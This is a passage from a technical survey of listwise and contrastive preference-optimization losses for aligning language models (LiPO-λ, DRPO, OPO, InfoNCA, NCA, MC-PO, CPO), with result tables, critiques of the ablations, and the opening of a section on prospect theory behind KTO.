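DPO and LiPO-λ differ only in the weights, so comparing them isolates the borrowed ingredient. With T5-large, the weights added 2.1 points on TL;DR and 1.5 on AnthropicHH according to the ranking model, and 1.2 and 3.1 points according to PaLM 2. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the gain on TL;DR according to PaLM 2 was slightly larger, at 1.4 points, but the other three gains were smaller:

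| T5-XXL policy | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, ranking model | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 96.2% | 82.4% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Listwise DPO | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 97.3% | 83.8% | 98.3% | 69.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for DPO and LiPO-λ don't overlap in any of the four comparisons when the ranking model is the judge, but they overlap in three when PaLM 2 is the judge, all except T5-large on AnthropicHH. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the ranking model isn't a neutral judge, since it also labelled the training lists and picked the best checkpoint of each run. LiPO-λ also makes more use of the ranking model's numerical labels than DPO does, so it could fit that model's quirks more closely. Liu and colleagues added PaLM 2 because a policy can learn to exploit the model that labels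 its data.

They also asked human raters to choose the best of three responses, with three raters per item and a majority vote.

| Task and policy | LiPO-λ | DPO, all pairs | Listwise DPO | No single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, T5-large | 40% | 19% | 16% | 25% |
| AnthropicHH, T5-large | 27% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| TL;DR, T5-XXL | 27% | 25% | 19% | 29% |

The first row is the best evidence for LiPO-λ because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Average quality ratings for the same summaries were closer, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ, 3.63 for DPO and 3.67 for listwise DPO. With the larger policy, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO fell to two percentage points. The human results don't include confidence intervals.

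In a test of list size on TL;DR, most losses improved with more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. With two responses, the positions are always 1 and 2, so the discount gap is constant and LiPO-λ is DPO weighted by the gain gap. In longer lists, the discount gap varies between pairs, and more pairs are nearly equal in quality. LiPO-λ's improvement could come from using the varying discount gap or from giving less weight to near-equal pairs, which DPO treats like any other pair.

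### A discount without a reader

In search, the discount approximates how users read a page. A chat user receives one response sampled from the policy. The list of eight exists only during training, and its order doesn't reflect which responses users are likely to receive. In the running example, the policy is about 8,100 times as likely to write B as C and over 3 million times as likely to write B as A, but the discount weights first place only 1.6 times as heavily as second and twice as heavily as third.

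For a user who gets a single response, the only version of DCG that might fit is one that counts just the first position. But ordinary LambdaLoss doesn't optimize NDCG well when NDCG counts only the top few positions. *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (2023) credits this finding to Rolf Jagerman and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss for such metrics in 2022.

DCG fits more naturally when someone uses the ranking itself. *RLPO* (2026) uses an NDCG-weighted pairwise loss to train a model to order product reviews, and the ranked list is the final output. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) trains a separate LambdaRank model to order answers sampled from a language model for the same question. Neither uses the metric to change the probabilities a language model assigns to its responses.

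Liu and colleagues defend DCG differently, citing a theorem by Yining Wang and colleagues that DCG-type measures can consistently identify the better of two substantially different rankers on almost all datasets. This is a good property for an evaluation metric, but the theorem concerns very long lists and doesn't imply that weighting pairs by DCG helps a policy learn from eight responses.

A simpler explanation for LiPO-λ's gains is that its weights use the score gaps between responses, which DPO and ListMLE discard. A ranking model that matches human preferences on only about 70% of pairs is presumably least reliable when two responses are nearly equal. The gain gap gives such pairs little weight, so it may help mainly by filtering out noisy labels, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading a ranked list.

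In an ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced the gain gap with 1, leaving only the positions, and in another run replaced the discount gap with 1, leaving only the score gaps. The full DCG weight did best on both datasets, which suggests that score gaps alone don't account for the whole improvement. The results appear only as a bar chart without printed values, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

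The ablation also can't show why the position factor helps. This factor gives more weight to the top of the list, as the story about the reader suggests, but it also favours pairs that the policy currently ranks far apart, and it changes with the ranking. Weighting pairs by the plain difference in rank would keep the last two features without favouring the top. The ablation can't show whether gain gaps help because they are part of DCG or because they indicate reliable labels, either.

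An experiment on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked conversations, used labels based only on rank, with no information about score gaps. Each prompt had three responses, so every list had the same labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, DPO 25.5% and listwise DPO 23.5%. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two and a half of the 155 test prompts, counting a tie as half a win. This is too little to show that the weights help when they carry no information about score gaps.

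### Training on NDCG itself

LambdaRank changes the weights in a pairwise loss, whereas *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) makes NDCG differentiable. Its method, DRPO, sorts the responses by repeatedly comparing neighbours. DRPO swaps two neighbours partially, by an amount that varies smoothly with the difference between their scores, where an ordinary sorting procedure would either swap them fully or leave them in place. After all the comparisons, each position contains a mixture of responses, and the average label of the mixture replaces the label in the NDCG formula.

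DRPO also scores responses differently. Its score is the average log-probability per token plus an adjustment that makes the required lead grow with the difference in rank, much like BRIO's margin. The table gives Qwen1.5 models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the chosen responses in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
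| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| Listwise DPO | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| DRPO with log-ratio score | 38.3% | |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

When both methods use the log-ratio score, DRPO leads LiPO-λ by 2.7 points, less than the reported spread of 3 to 4 points for either method. Their reward-model ratings were almost equal, at 53.9% and 53.7%. Differentiating NDCG may therefore add little to LambdaRank's weighting, and much of DRPO's advantage comes from its new score. That score also raised PiRank, an earlier differentiable approximation of ranking metrics, from 26.1% to 42.4% on the smaller model, level with DRPO.

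Replacing the NDCG loss with one that only matches the correct order lowered DRPO's win rate from 42.8% to 33.1%. This removes the position weights and the score gaps at the same time, so it leaves the question from the LiPO ablation open. A test of the discount is more informative. Zhou and colleagues tried four functions of the position r on the smaller model:

| Discount | Weight of eighth place relative to first | GPT-4 win rate | Reward-model win rate |
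|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√r | 35% | 40.5% | 79.3% |
| 1/log(1 + r) | 32% | 42.8% | 79.9% |
| 1/r | 13% | 43.4% | 78.3% |
| 1/r² | 2% | 40.4% | 79.3% |

All the differences are within the reported spreads. Zhou and colleagues justify the discount by comparing users' focus on top results with people's preference for better responses. If that explained why the discount works, reducing the weight of eighth place from 35% to 2% should visibly change the results. NDCG needs some discount, because with a constant one every order would have the same value. But any decreasing discount gives the correct order the highest NDCG, and these results suggest that the exact shape is unimportant.

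On Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, DRPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. The DPO figure and the starting model's 8.4% match those in the SimPO paper. The comparison omits SimPO, which reached 21.5% in that paper.

### Closer approximations and worse policies

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, use another smooth sorting method and keep the log-ratio score. Their method, OPO, has a temperature that controls how closely the loss follows true NDCG. They trained models on lists of eight responses labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. The table gives win rates against each model's supervised fine-tuned version, judged by ArmoRM and, on AlpacaEval, by GPT-4 Turbo.

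| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, ArmoRM | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, ArmoRM | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 56.9% | 58.0% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| DPO, best against each other response | 58.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| DPO, all pairs | 60.5% | 57.2% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| LambdaRank weights (LiPO-λ) | 59.0% | 58.7% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| OPO | 61.4% | 61.6% | 83.1% | 87.5% |

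In this independent test of LiPO-λ, its weights gave a slightly lower win rate than DPO on all pairs when ArmoRM was the judge, but a higher one on AlpacaEval. The advantage in this case therefore does not come from fitting the preferences of the model that labelled the data. But DPO trained on the best response against each of the others did as well on AlpacaEval without score gaps or a discount, so concentrating on the best response may have been enough in these runs. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, LiPO-λ scored 69.1% with Mistral-7B, compared with 63.4% for this version of DPO.

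Zhao and colleagues found that performance tended to decline as OPO's loss approximated NDCG more closely. They suggest that a close approximation has flat regions with no gradient and can push down good responses whose labels are nearly tied. The flat regions make optimization harder but don't make NDCG a bad goal. Still, if the gains came from matching the metric, a closer match should help at least until the gradients disappear.

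Other ablations support the same conclusion. Replacing the gain 2^ψ − 1 with ψ changed the small model's win rate by less than a point, as expected for labels between 0 and 1. Counting only the top four of the eight positions lowered its win rate, as measured by a separate preference model, from 64.3% to 61.9%, so the lower positions were useful despite their discount. Removing a correction that makes each response count exactly once across all positions caused the largest drop, to 57.3%.

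*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025), a revised version of this work, reports that NDCG losses also raise ranking accuracy more than losses based on the Bradley-Terry model do.

*Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses LiPO-λ's own loss to align responses across languages, because a single chosen-rejected pair cannot represent both language and quality. These methods use the original LambdaRank weights, though, and later versions may be better. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared LambdaRank with three objectives from the LambdaLoss family, using preferences from two reward models but without training a policy. The newer objectives scored between 0.72 and 0.77, against 0.70 and 0.71 for LambdaRank and about 0.61 without learning to rank.

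Score gaps are also useful only if the scores are reliable. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) discards the gaps when training language-model agents, because the rewards for long sequences of actions are sparse and noisy. The method draws small batches of past attempts, keeps the best few from each by rank alone and trains on those. It matched two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a puzzle game and a search task.

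## Telling data from noise: from noise-contrastive estimation to InfoNCA and NCA

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, compares samples by where they came from, whereas the losses taken from ranking compare responses by quality. NCE suits unnormalized models, which give every item x a positive number f(x) but do not guarantee that the numbers add up to one. Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood requires the sum of f over all possible items, which is usually as hard to compute as Z(x).

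### Learning a density by classification

NCE mixes equal numbers of real samples and samples from a noise distribution, and trains a classifier to separate them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that item x is real is

p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_noise(x)) = σ(log p_data(x) − log p_noise(x))

The classifier uses the same formula with f in place of p_data, so it gives the right probabilities only if f equals p_data. Suppose x is twice as common in the data as in the noise. The correct probability that x came from the data is then 2/3, which the classifier gives only when f(x) is twice p_noise(x). Doubling f everywhere would raise this probability to 4/5, and the classifier would classify too much noise as data. The noise samples therefore fix the overall scale of f without requiring anyone to compute the sum.

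For this to work, the user must be able to sample from the noise distribution and compute its probabilities, and the distribution must cover every item that can occur in the data. The noise should also resemble the data. *Analysis of Predictive Coding Models for Phonemic Representation Learning in Small Datasets* (2020) states this assumption for the related InfoNCE loss. If the noise and the data are very different, the classifier can separate them by a crude feature and learn little else.

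A frozen language model works well as a noise distribution because it is easy to sample from, provides exact probabilities and gives every text a nonzero probability. But the policy is also a language model, so its probabilities already sum to one, and it doesn't have the unknown normalizer that NCE is designed to handle. In alignment, the optimal policy is the distribution with the unknown normalizer.

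Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turned NCE into a multiple-choice task. Their InfoNCE loss presents N items together with a context c, such as the beginning of a recording. One item is the true continuation and the other N − 1, the negatives, come from the general distribution of items. The loss is

−log [f(x_true, c) / sum over j of f(xⱼ, c)]

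At the optimum, f(x, c) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), regardless of the number of negatives. This result is weaker than NCE's because multiplying f by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine the scale of f.

The choice of negatives made a large difference in their speech experiments. With negatives from a mixture of speakers, a simple classifier on the learned representation identified 64.6% of speech sounds correctly. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when no negatives came from the same recording as the positive example, but was 65.2% when they all did. A negative from another speaker is presumably easy to reject by voice alone, regardless of what is said.

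### InfoNCA

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) adapted InfoNCE and NCE to language models as InfoNCA and NCA. The reference model supplies the noise and the optimal policy supplies the real sample. They write the coefficient of the KL penalty as a temperature α, so that π_opt = π_ref × exp(r/α) / Z(x), and keep β for scaling the log-ratio.

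Suppose someone draws one response from π_opt and K − 1 from π_ref, then shuffles them. If yᵢ is the one from π_opt, the probability of the whole list is

π_opt(yᵢ|x) × product over j ≠ i of π_ref(yⱼ|x) = [π_opt(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x)] × product over all j of π_ref(yⱼ|x)

The product over all j is the same for every i and cancels in Bayes' rule. The ratio in brackets equals exp(r/α)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels too. The probability that yᵢ came from the optimal policy is therefore

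wᵢ = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/α) / sum over j of exp(r(x, yⱼ)/α)

The policy's own prediction has the same form, with its score s in place of r/α. Training on this task directly would require samples from π_opt, which is the distribution that training is supposed to produce. Chen and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling. They treat all K responses as samples from π_ref and count each one as the optimal policy's response with weight wᵢ, which gives the loss

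− sum over i of wᵢ × log [exp(sᵢ) / sum over j of exp(sⱼ)]

With α = 0.2, the four responses in the running example have soft labels wᵢ of 0.73, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.01. The policy predicts 0.21, 0.39, 0.26 and 0.14, so the loss is 1.44. The minimum loss is 0.81, the entropy of the labels, though Chen and colleagues mistakenly give it as zero. The policy reaches this minimum when each difference in score equals the difference in reward divided by α, so A's score must exceed B's by 1.5. At β = 0.1, this requires a log-ratio difference of 15 nats, which is the optimum for a KL coefficient of αβ = 0.02. The proof that InfoNCA recovers π_opt at temperature α therefore holds as stated only for β = 1.

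With two responses, w₁ is σ((r₁ − r₂)/α). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it gives the probability that y₁ came from the optimal policy, rather than the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. As α approaches zero, the better response's label goes to 1 and the other's to 0. If y₁ is the better response, the loss becomes −log σ(s₁ − s₂), which is the DPO loss. Because both derivations lead to the same loss, a good result for DPO is not evidence for one over the other.

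For longer lists, a temperature near zero reduces InfoNCA to choosing the best response, which is the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model. InfoNCA then also has that model's problem with nearly identical responses.

### NCA and self-normalization

NCA follows the original NCE and classifies one response at a time. If a response is equally likely to come from π_opt or π_ref, the probability that it came from π_opt is

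exp(r/α) / (Z(x) + exp(r/α))

There is no second response to cancel Z(x), so Chen and colleagues absorb it into the score, and the policy's prediction becomes σ(s). The loss is

− sum over i of [wᵢ × log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) × log σ(−sᵢ)]

The first term raises each score in proportion to its soft label, and the second lowers all of them. The two terms balance at sᵢ = log(K × wᵢ). The table shows the push on each score, which is the negative slope of the loss.

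| Response | Soft label | InfoNCA push at the start | InfoNCA push now | NCA push now | NCA target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | +0.48 | +0.51 | +0.29 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.43 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.93 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −2.93 |

When training starts, every score is zero and InfoNCA's push on each response is the soft label minus 1/4. NCA's initial push is exactly half that, so the two methods can differ in direction only after the scores change. InfoNCA's pushes always add up to zero because it acts only on relative scores, while NCA's can have a nonzero sum, which is +0.05 in this example.

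The difference is easiest to see with a single pair at zero temperature, where the NCA loss is

−log σ(s_chosen) − ½ log σ(−s_chosen) − ½ log σ(−s_rejected)

For A chosen over B, this loss is 1.55. Lowering both log-probabilities by 5 nats, which doesn't affect the DPO loss, raises it to 1.63. NCA also gives the chosen response a target score of log 2, or 0.69, while the rejected response's score has no lower limit. These differences matter because DPO often makes both responses less likely. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training.

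They call NCA's score self-normalized, meaning the average of exp(s) over the reference model's responses is one. The targets in the table satisfy this because their exponentials (2.91, 0.65, 0.39 and 0.05) average to one. With β = 1, exp(s) is π/π_ref, whose average under the reference model is one for every policy. If each of the four responses accounted for a quarter of the reference model's output, a policy that met the targets would give the responses probabilities equal to their soft labels.

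This no longer works when β is below 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(s) is then below one for every policy except the reference model, so no policy can meet all the targets. At β = 0.1, A's target requires a probability 43,000 times the reference model's. A policy can reach that ratio for a single text, but not for a quarter of all outputs. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.01 or 0.1 in their experiments. With those values, NCA is better understood as a loss that supports the probability of good training responses than as a way to estimate π_opt.

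NCA's scores are also not fully absolute, because Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) from the responses in the list. If the list contained only A and B, A's target would be 0.49 instead of 1.07.

### Results on rated responses

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. The DPO baseline paired the best response with one of the other three at random. Two variants used all four responses, either by pairing the best with each of the others or by using all six pairs. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the AlpacaEval results use the first version of that benchmark. For the last column, people compared answers to the MT-Bench questions.

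| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2% | |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9% | |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.6% | |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA leads on both automatic benchmarks, but the margins are small and the table has no error estimates. GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged these benchmarks. The human judges slightly preferred DPO with three pairs per prompt to InfoNCA, which weakens the paper's claim that combining pairs is a worse way to use the extra responses.

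Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to using all the information in the ratings, but their default temperature makes this unlikely. At α = 0.01, a response rated half a point above another gets a soft label e⁵⁰ times as large, so apart from ties, the best response has a label of almost exactly 1. In these runs, InfoNCA ignored the sizes of the rating gaps, as DPO does, and differed from DPO only in comparing the best response with three others at once. Tang and Feng's Plackett-Luce model trained on the best response uses the same loss, and its length-corrected win rate was almost the same as DPO's.

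The number of responses did seem to help. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the best response and varied how many others accompanied it:

| Responses per prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | 90.7% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

As expected, InfoNCA with two responses scores about the same as DPO in the previous table. The extra responses are all worse than the best one, so supervised fine-tuning on the best response could not have used them.

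Another ablation removed the noise distribution's probability from the score, leaving β log π. InfoNCA's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82, both below the starting model, while the KL divergence rose from under 0.5 to over 3. Adding a supervised term raised the scores to 7.15 and 6.88. NCE requires the noise probability in the score, so the drop is consistent with the theory. But the reference model, which serves as the noise distribution, also keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the recovery with a supervised term suggests that much of the reference model's value comes from this constraint.

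### Math and coding

NCA's best results came from UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. With only preference pairs, InfoNCA is the same as DPO, so the comparison is between DPO and NCA. The table shows some of the eight tests and the average over all eight. GSM-Plus, MATH and SVAMP test math, and HumanEval and LeetCode test coding.

| Model | GSM-Plus | MATH | SVAMP | HumanEval | LeetCode | Average of eight |
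|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 28.5 | 5.8 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 3.3 | 24.5 |
| + DPO | 12.1 | 6.4 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 25.5 |
| + NCA | 32.3 | 11.7 | 65.3 | 26.8 | 3.3 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, starting model | 57.6 | 40.1 | 85.9 | 61.0 | 16.7 | 56.3 |
| + DPO | 55.8 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 47.6 | 17.2 | 50.1 |
| + NCA | 61.5 | 41.6 | 86.8 | 62.8 | 21.1 | 57.9 |

For the smaller model, the gain is in math, and NCA did worse than DPO on HumanEval. For the larger model, DPO lowered the average by 6 points and NCA raised it by less than 2, so most of NCA's advantage there comes from avoiding DPO's drop.

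Chen and colleagues had also fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's preferred answers beforehand, whereas the smaller one started as a general chat model. Because NCA raises the probability of preferred answers, the smaller model may have gained much of what ordinary supervised training on them would have provided. This would explain why the gain shrank from 11 points to under 2. The experiment did not include a comparison with DPO plus a supervised term, which would have tested this explanation.

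Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for tasks where good answers are rare and the preferred response is often correct, and suggest that DPO may suit general instruction-following better. They reason that keeping the preferred answer's likelihood high matters more when that answer is right than when it is only the better of two. They also found that NCA worked across a wider range of settings, while DPO sometimes collapsed.

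### The softmax loss in LiPO

In the LiPO experiments, a softmax loss that Liu and colleagues identify with this method did much worse than DPO. They argue that this kind of loss works best with sparse labels, such as clicks, where most items are labeled zero. Responses sampled from a decent model are all plausible, so nearly all have labels well above zero.

Liu and colleagues' loss computes those labels differently from InfoNCA, dividing each raw label by the sum of the raw labels without exponentiating first. For the running example this gives 0.43, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.05, which are much flatter than InfoNCA's labels at α = 0.2. A's optimal lead over B shrinks from 1.5 to 0.41. At the start of training, B's score would rise instead of falling as it does under InfoNCA, because 0.29 is above 1/4.

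The flatter labels may explain the poor result, though no experiment has tested this. The idea fits Liu and colleagues' account, because a low temperature makes the labels sparse. However, Chen and colleagues tried temperatures up to 3.33, at which a one-point difference in rating makes one label only 1.35 times as large as another, and reported that MT-Bench scores depended less on α than on β.

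### Where the responses come from

The derivation of InfoNCA assumes that all the responses come from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models. This mismatch is less serious for InfoNCA than it looks, because the loss for any list is lowest when score differences equal reward differences divided by α, regardless of which models wrote the responses. The source of the responses determines which texts the policy learns about and how much an error on each text adds to the loss.

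NCA depends more on the source of the responses because it uses them to estimate Z(x). If the responses in the dataset are better than the reference model's own, the average of exp(r/α) is too high, so every target score is too low.

The LiPO data fit the assumption much better because the reference model generated all the responses, though with sampling settings that favoured likely tokens. The softmax loss still did poorly, so drawing the noise from the right distribution is not enough for good results.

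Preference pairs fit the theory less well, because it requires the chosen response to be a sample from the optimal policy. Picking the better of two samples from the reference model can at most double the probability of any text, while the optimal policy may raise it a thousandfold. DPO still has the right optimum if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, but that model then justifies the loss without the noise-contrastive interpretation.

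### Harder negatives through contrastive divergence

If rejected responses are noise samples, the sampling literature might help in choosing them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from maximum likelihood. They define an unnormalized model, a proposal distribution times exp(s), and fit it to a response y₀ from the optimal policy by minimizing

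−s(x, y₀) + log Z_s(x)

where Z_s(x) is the average of exp(s) over the proposal distribution. They estimate Z_s(x) from y₀ and M noise samples, as the average of their exponentials. With M = 1, the loss is

−s(x, y₀) + log [exp(s(x, y₀)) + exp(s(x, y₁))] = −log σ(s(x, y₀) − s(x, y₁))

up to a constant, and this is DPO again. The rejected response now serves to estimate a normalizer, and a single sample is a crude estimate.

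The gradient of log Z_s(x) is an average over the fitted model's own distribution, so responses that the model scores highly matter most. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002, approximates such averages with a short chain of random steps that starts from real data. MC-PO, the version for language models, uses a single step, which draws the rejected response from a set of candidates with probability proportional to exp(s). In the running example, with A as the preferred response, it would pick B 49% of the time, C 33% and D 18%. As training lowers B's score, it would pick C and D more often.

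MC-PO does not follow the theory exactly. Sampling negatives in proportion to exp(s) already gives them the right weight, so the gradient should lower their scores without further weighting. MC-PO instead uses them in the DPO loss, whose weight σ(−m) favours hard negatives a second time.

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different models. They used the top response as the preferred one and dropped the second-best to reduce noise. For DPO, they drew the negative at random from the remaining five. They trained a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own responses. A language model judged the answers against GPT-4's, and the figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.

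| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-8B, Arena-Hard | Llama-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 75.9 ± 0.8 |
| NCA | 17.3 ± 0.4 | 39.9 ± 0.8 | 20.5 ± 0.4 | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 58.0 ± 0.4 | 72.4 ± 0.2 |
| CPO | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 55.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.5 | 77.9 ± 1.8 |
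| MC-PO | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.8 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

MC-PO has the highest mean of these four methods in five of the six columns. Its largest leads over DPO are on Mistral-7B, where DPO's results vary so much between runs that the leads mean little. On the other models it leads DPO by 1 to 4 points and takes about 30% longer to train. NCA scores below DPO in every column, which is consistent with the advice to keep it for reasoning tasks.

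The evidence for choosing hard negatives is clearer in a test with more negatives. Increasing the number of random negatives from one to three raised the Llama-8B model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 33.7% to 34.4%. The same increase with MC-PO's negatives raised it from 35.8% to 37.4%, and raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 63.8% to 66.2%. Using random negatives in this experiment amounts to InfoNCA at zero temperature, so the benefit of extra responses that Chen, He and colleagues reported may depend on which responses are used. Always choosing the lowest-scoring candidate as the negative gave worse and more variable results.

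Chen, Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the advantage of online training, in which the policy writes the responses. They prove that the gradient of the estimated log Z_s(x) is unbiased when the preferred response comes from the fitted model. But if the preferred response were sampled from that model without any selection, the two terms of the gradient would cancel on average and the policy would learn nothing. Learning depends on picking the best of several samples, which the proof does not cover. Their online version matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 72.6%, and beat it on Arena-Hard by 77.7% to 73.3%.

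### Contrastive Preference Optimization

CPO in the table stands for Contrastive Preference Optimization, which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed for machine translation in the paper of the same name. "Contrastive" here refers only to comparison. They mention contrastive learning with hard negatives as a style and cite InfoNCE among the examples, but they derive their loss from DPO with a uniform reference model, plus a supervised term, and the derivation doesn't involve classifying data against noise. If the loss were read as NCE, the noise would be uniform over all texts and therefore almost entirely gibberish, while the actual negatives are good translations.

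Xu and colleagues collected three translations of each sentence, one each from a person, GPT-4 and ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve. They used two evaluation models to pick the best and the worst. Even the worst was often nearly right, and the aim was to teach ALMA to avoid small flaws. On XCOMET, one of the evaluation models, ALMA's average score for translations out of English rose from 92.8 to 94.1 with CPO, while DPO lowered it to 92.3. Bilingual raters scored a sample of translations from Chinese at 4.86 out of 6 before CPO and 5.16 after. Much of CPO's lead over DPO may come from its supervised term, since adding that term to DPO also improved it significantly.

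One ablation bears directly on the choice of noise. Xu and colleagues replaced the natural negatives with damaged copies of the preferred translation, made by deleting words at random and swapping neighbouring ones:

| Training | XCOMET, into English | XCOMET, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| Supervised training on preferred translations | 88.4 | 92.5 |
| CPO with damaged copies as negatives | 88.2 | 92.8 |
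| CPO with natural negatives | 89.1 | 94.1 |

The damaged copies added almost nothing to supervised training. A good translation model presumably already assigns low probability to scrambled text, so it learns little from rejecting it, just as a model learns little from telling speakers apart by voice.

Negatives that closely resemble the preferred response can also do harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues made negatives for the Llama-8B model by swapping just two tokens of the preferred response. DPO trained with only these negatives had a win rate of 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6% when it sampled negatives at random from a set that included them, and 29.0% for MC-PO. In classical NCE, noise that is very close to the data makes the test more demanding. But a language model builds both responses from nearly the same tokens, so lowering the probability of the negative can easily lower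 that of the preferred response too.

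## Gains and losses: from prospect theory to KTO

NCA scores each response separately, but it needs several responses to each prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, needs only one, with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues based its loss on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain why people often don't choose the option with the highest expected value when outcomes are uncertain.

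### The value function

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they already own. The value function converts this gain or loss into felt value. Tversky and Kahneman gave it the following form in 1992:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

Here z is the outcome and z₀ the reference point. An exponent α below 1 means each further dollar counts for less than the one before, whether gained or lost. The curve is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses, which makes people cautious when choosing between gains and willing to gamble when choosing between losses. A coefficient λ above 1 expresses loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what sure amount they would accept in place of various gambles, and found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

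With these medians, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.5. Doubling the gain multiplies its value by 1.84, so each half of the curve is close to a straight line. A person with these parameters would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could also win about $251. (This calculation leaves out probability weighting, the other part of prospect theory, which KTO also leaves out because users never see a language model's full distribution.)

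### How large loss aversion is

The 1979 paper offered little evidence for loss aversion. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, cites Eldad Yechiam's criticism that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for it without reporting any experiments to support it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, later combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The original estimate of 2.25 lies just above this interval.

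Smaller meta-analyses found less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses, and estimates of 1.49 and 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of brand choice. With the same curvature, the coin flip would require a win of $214 at λ = 1.955 and $136 at λ = 1.31.

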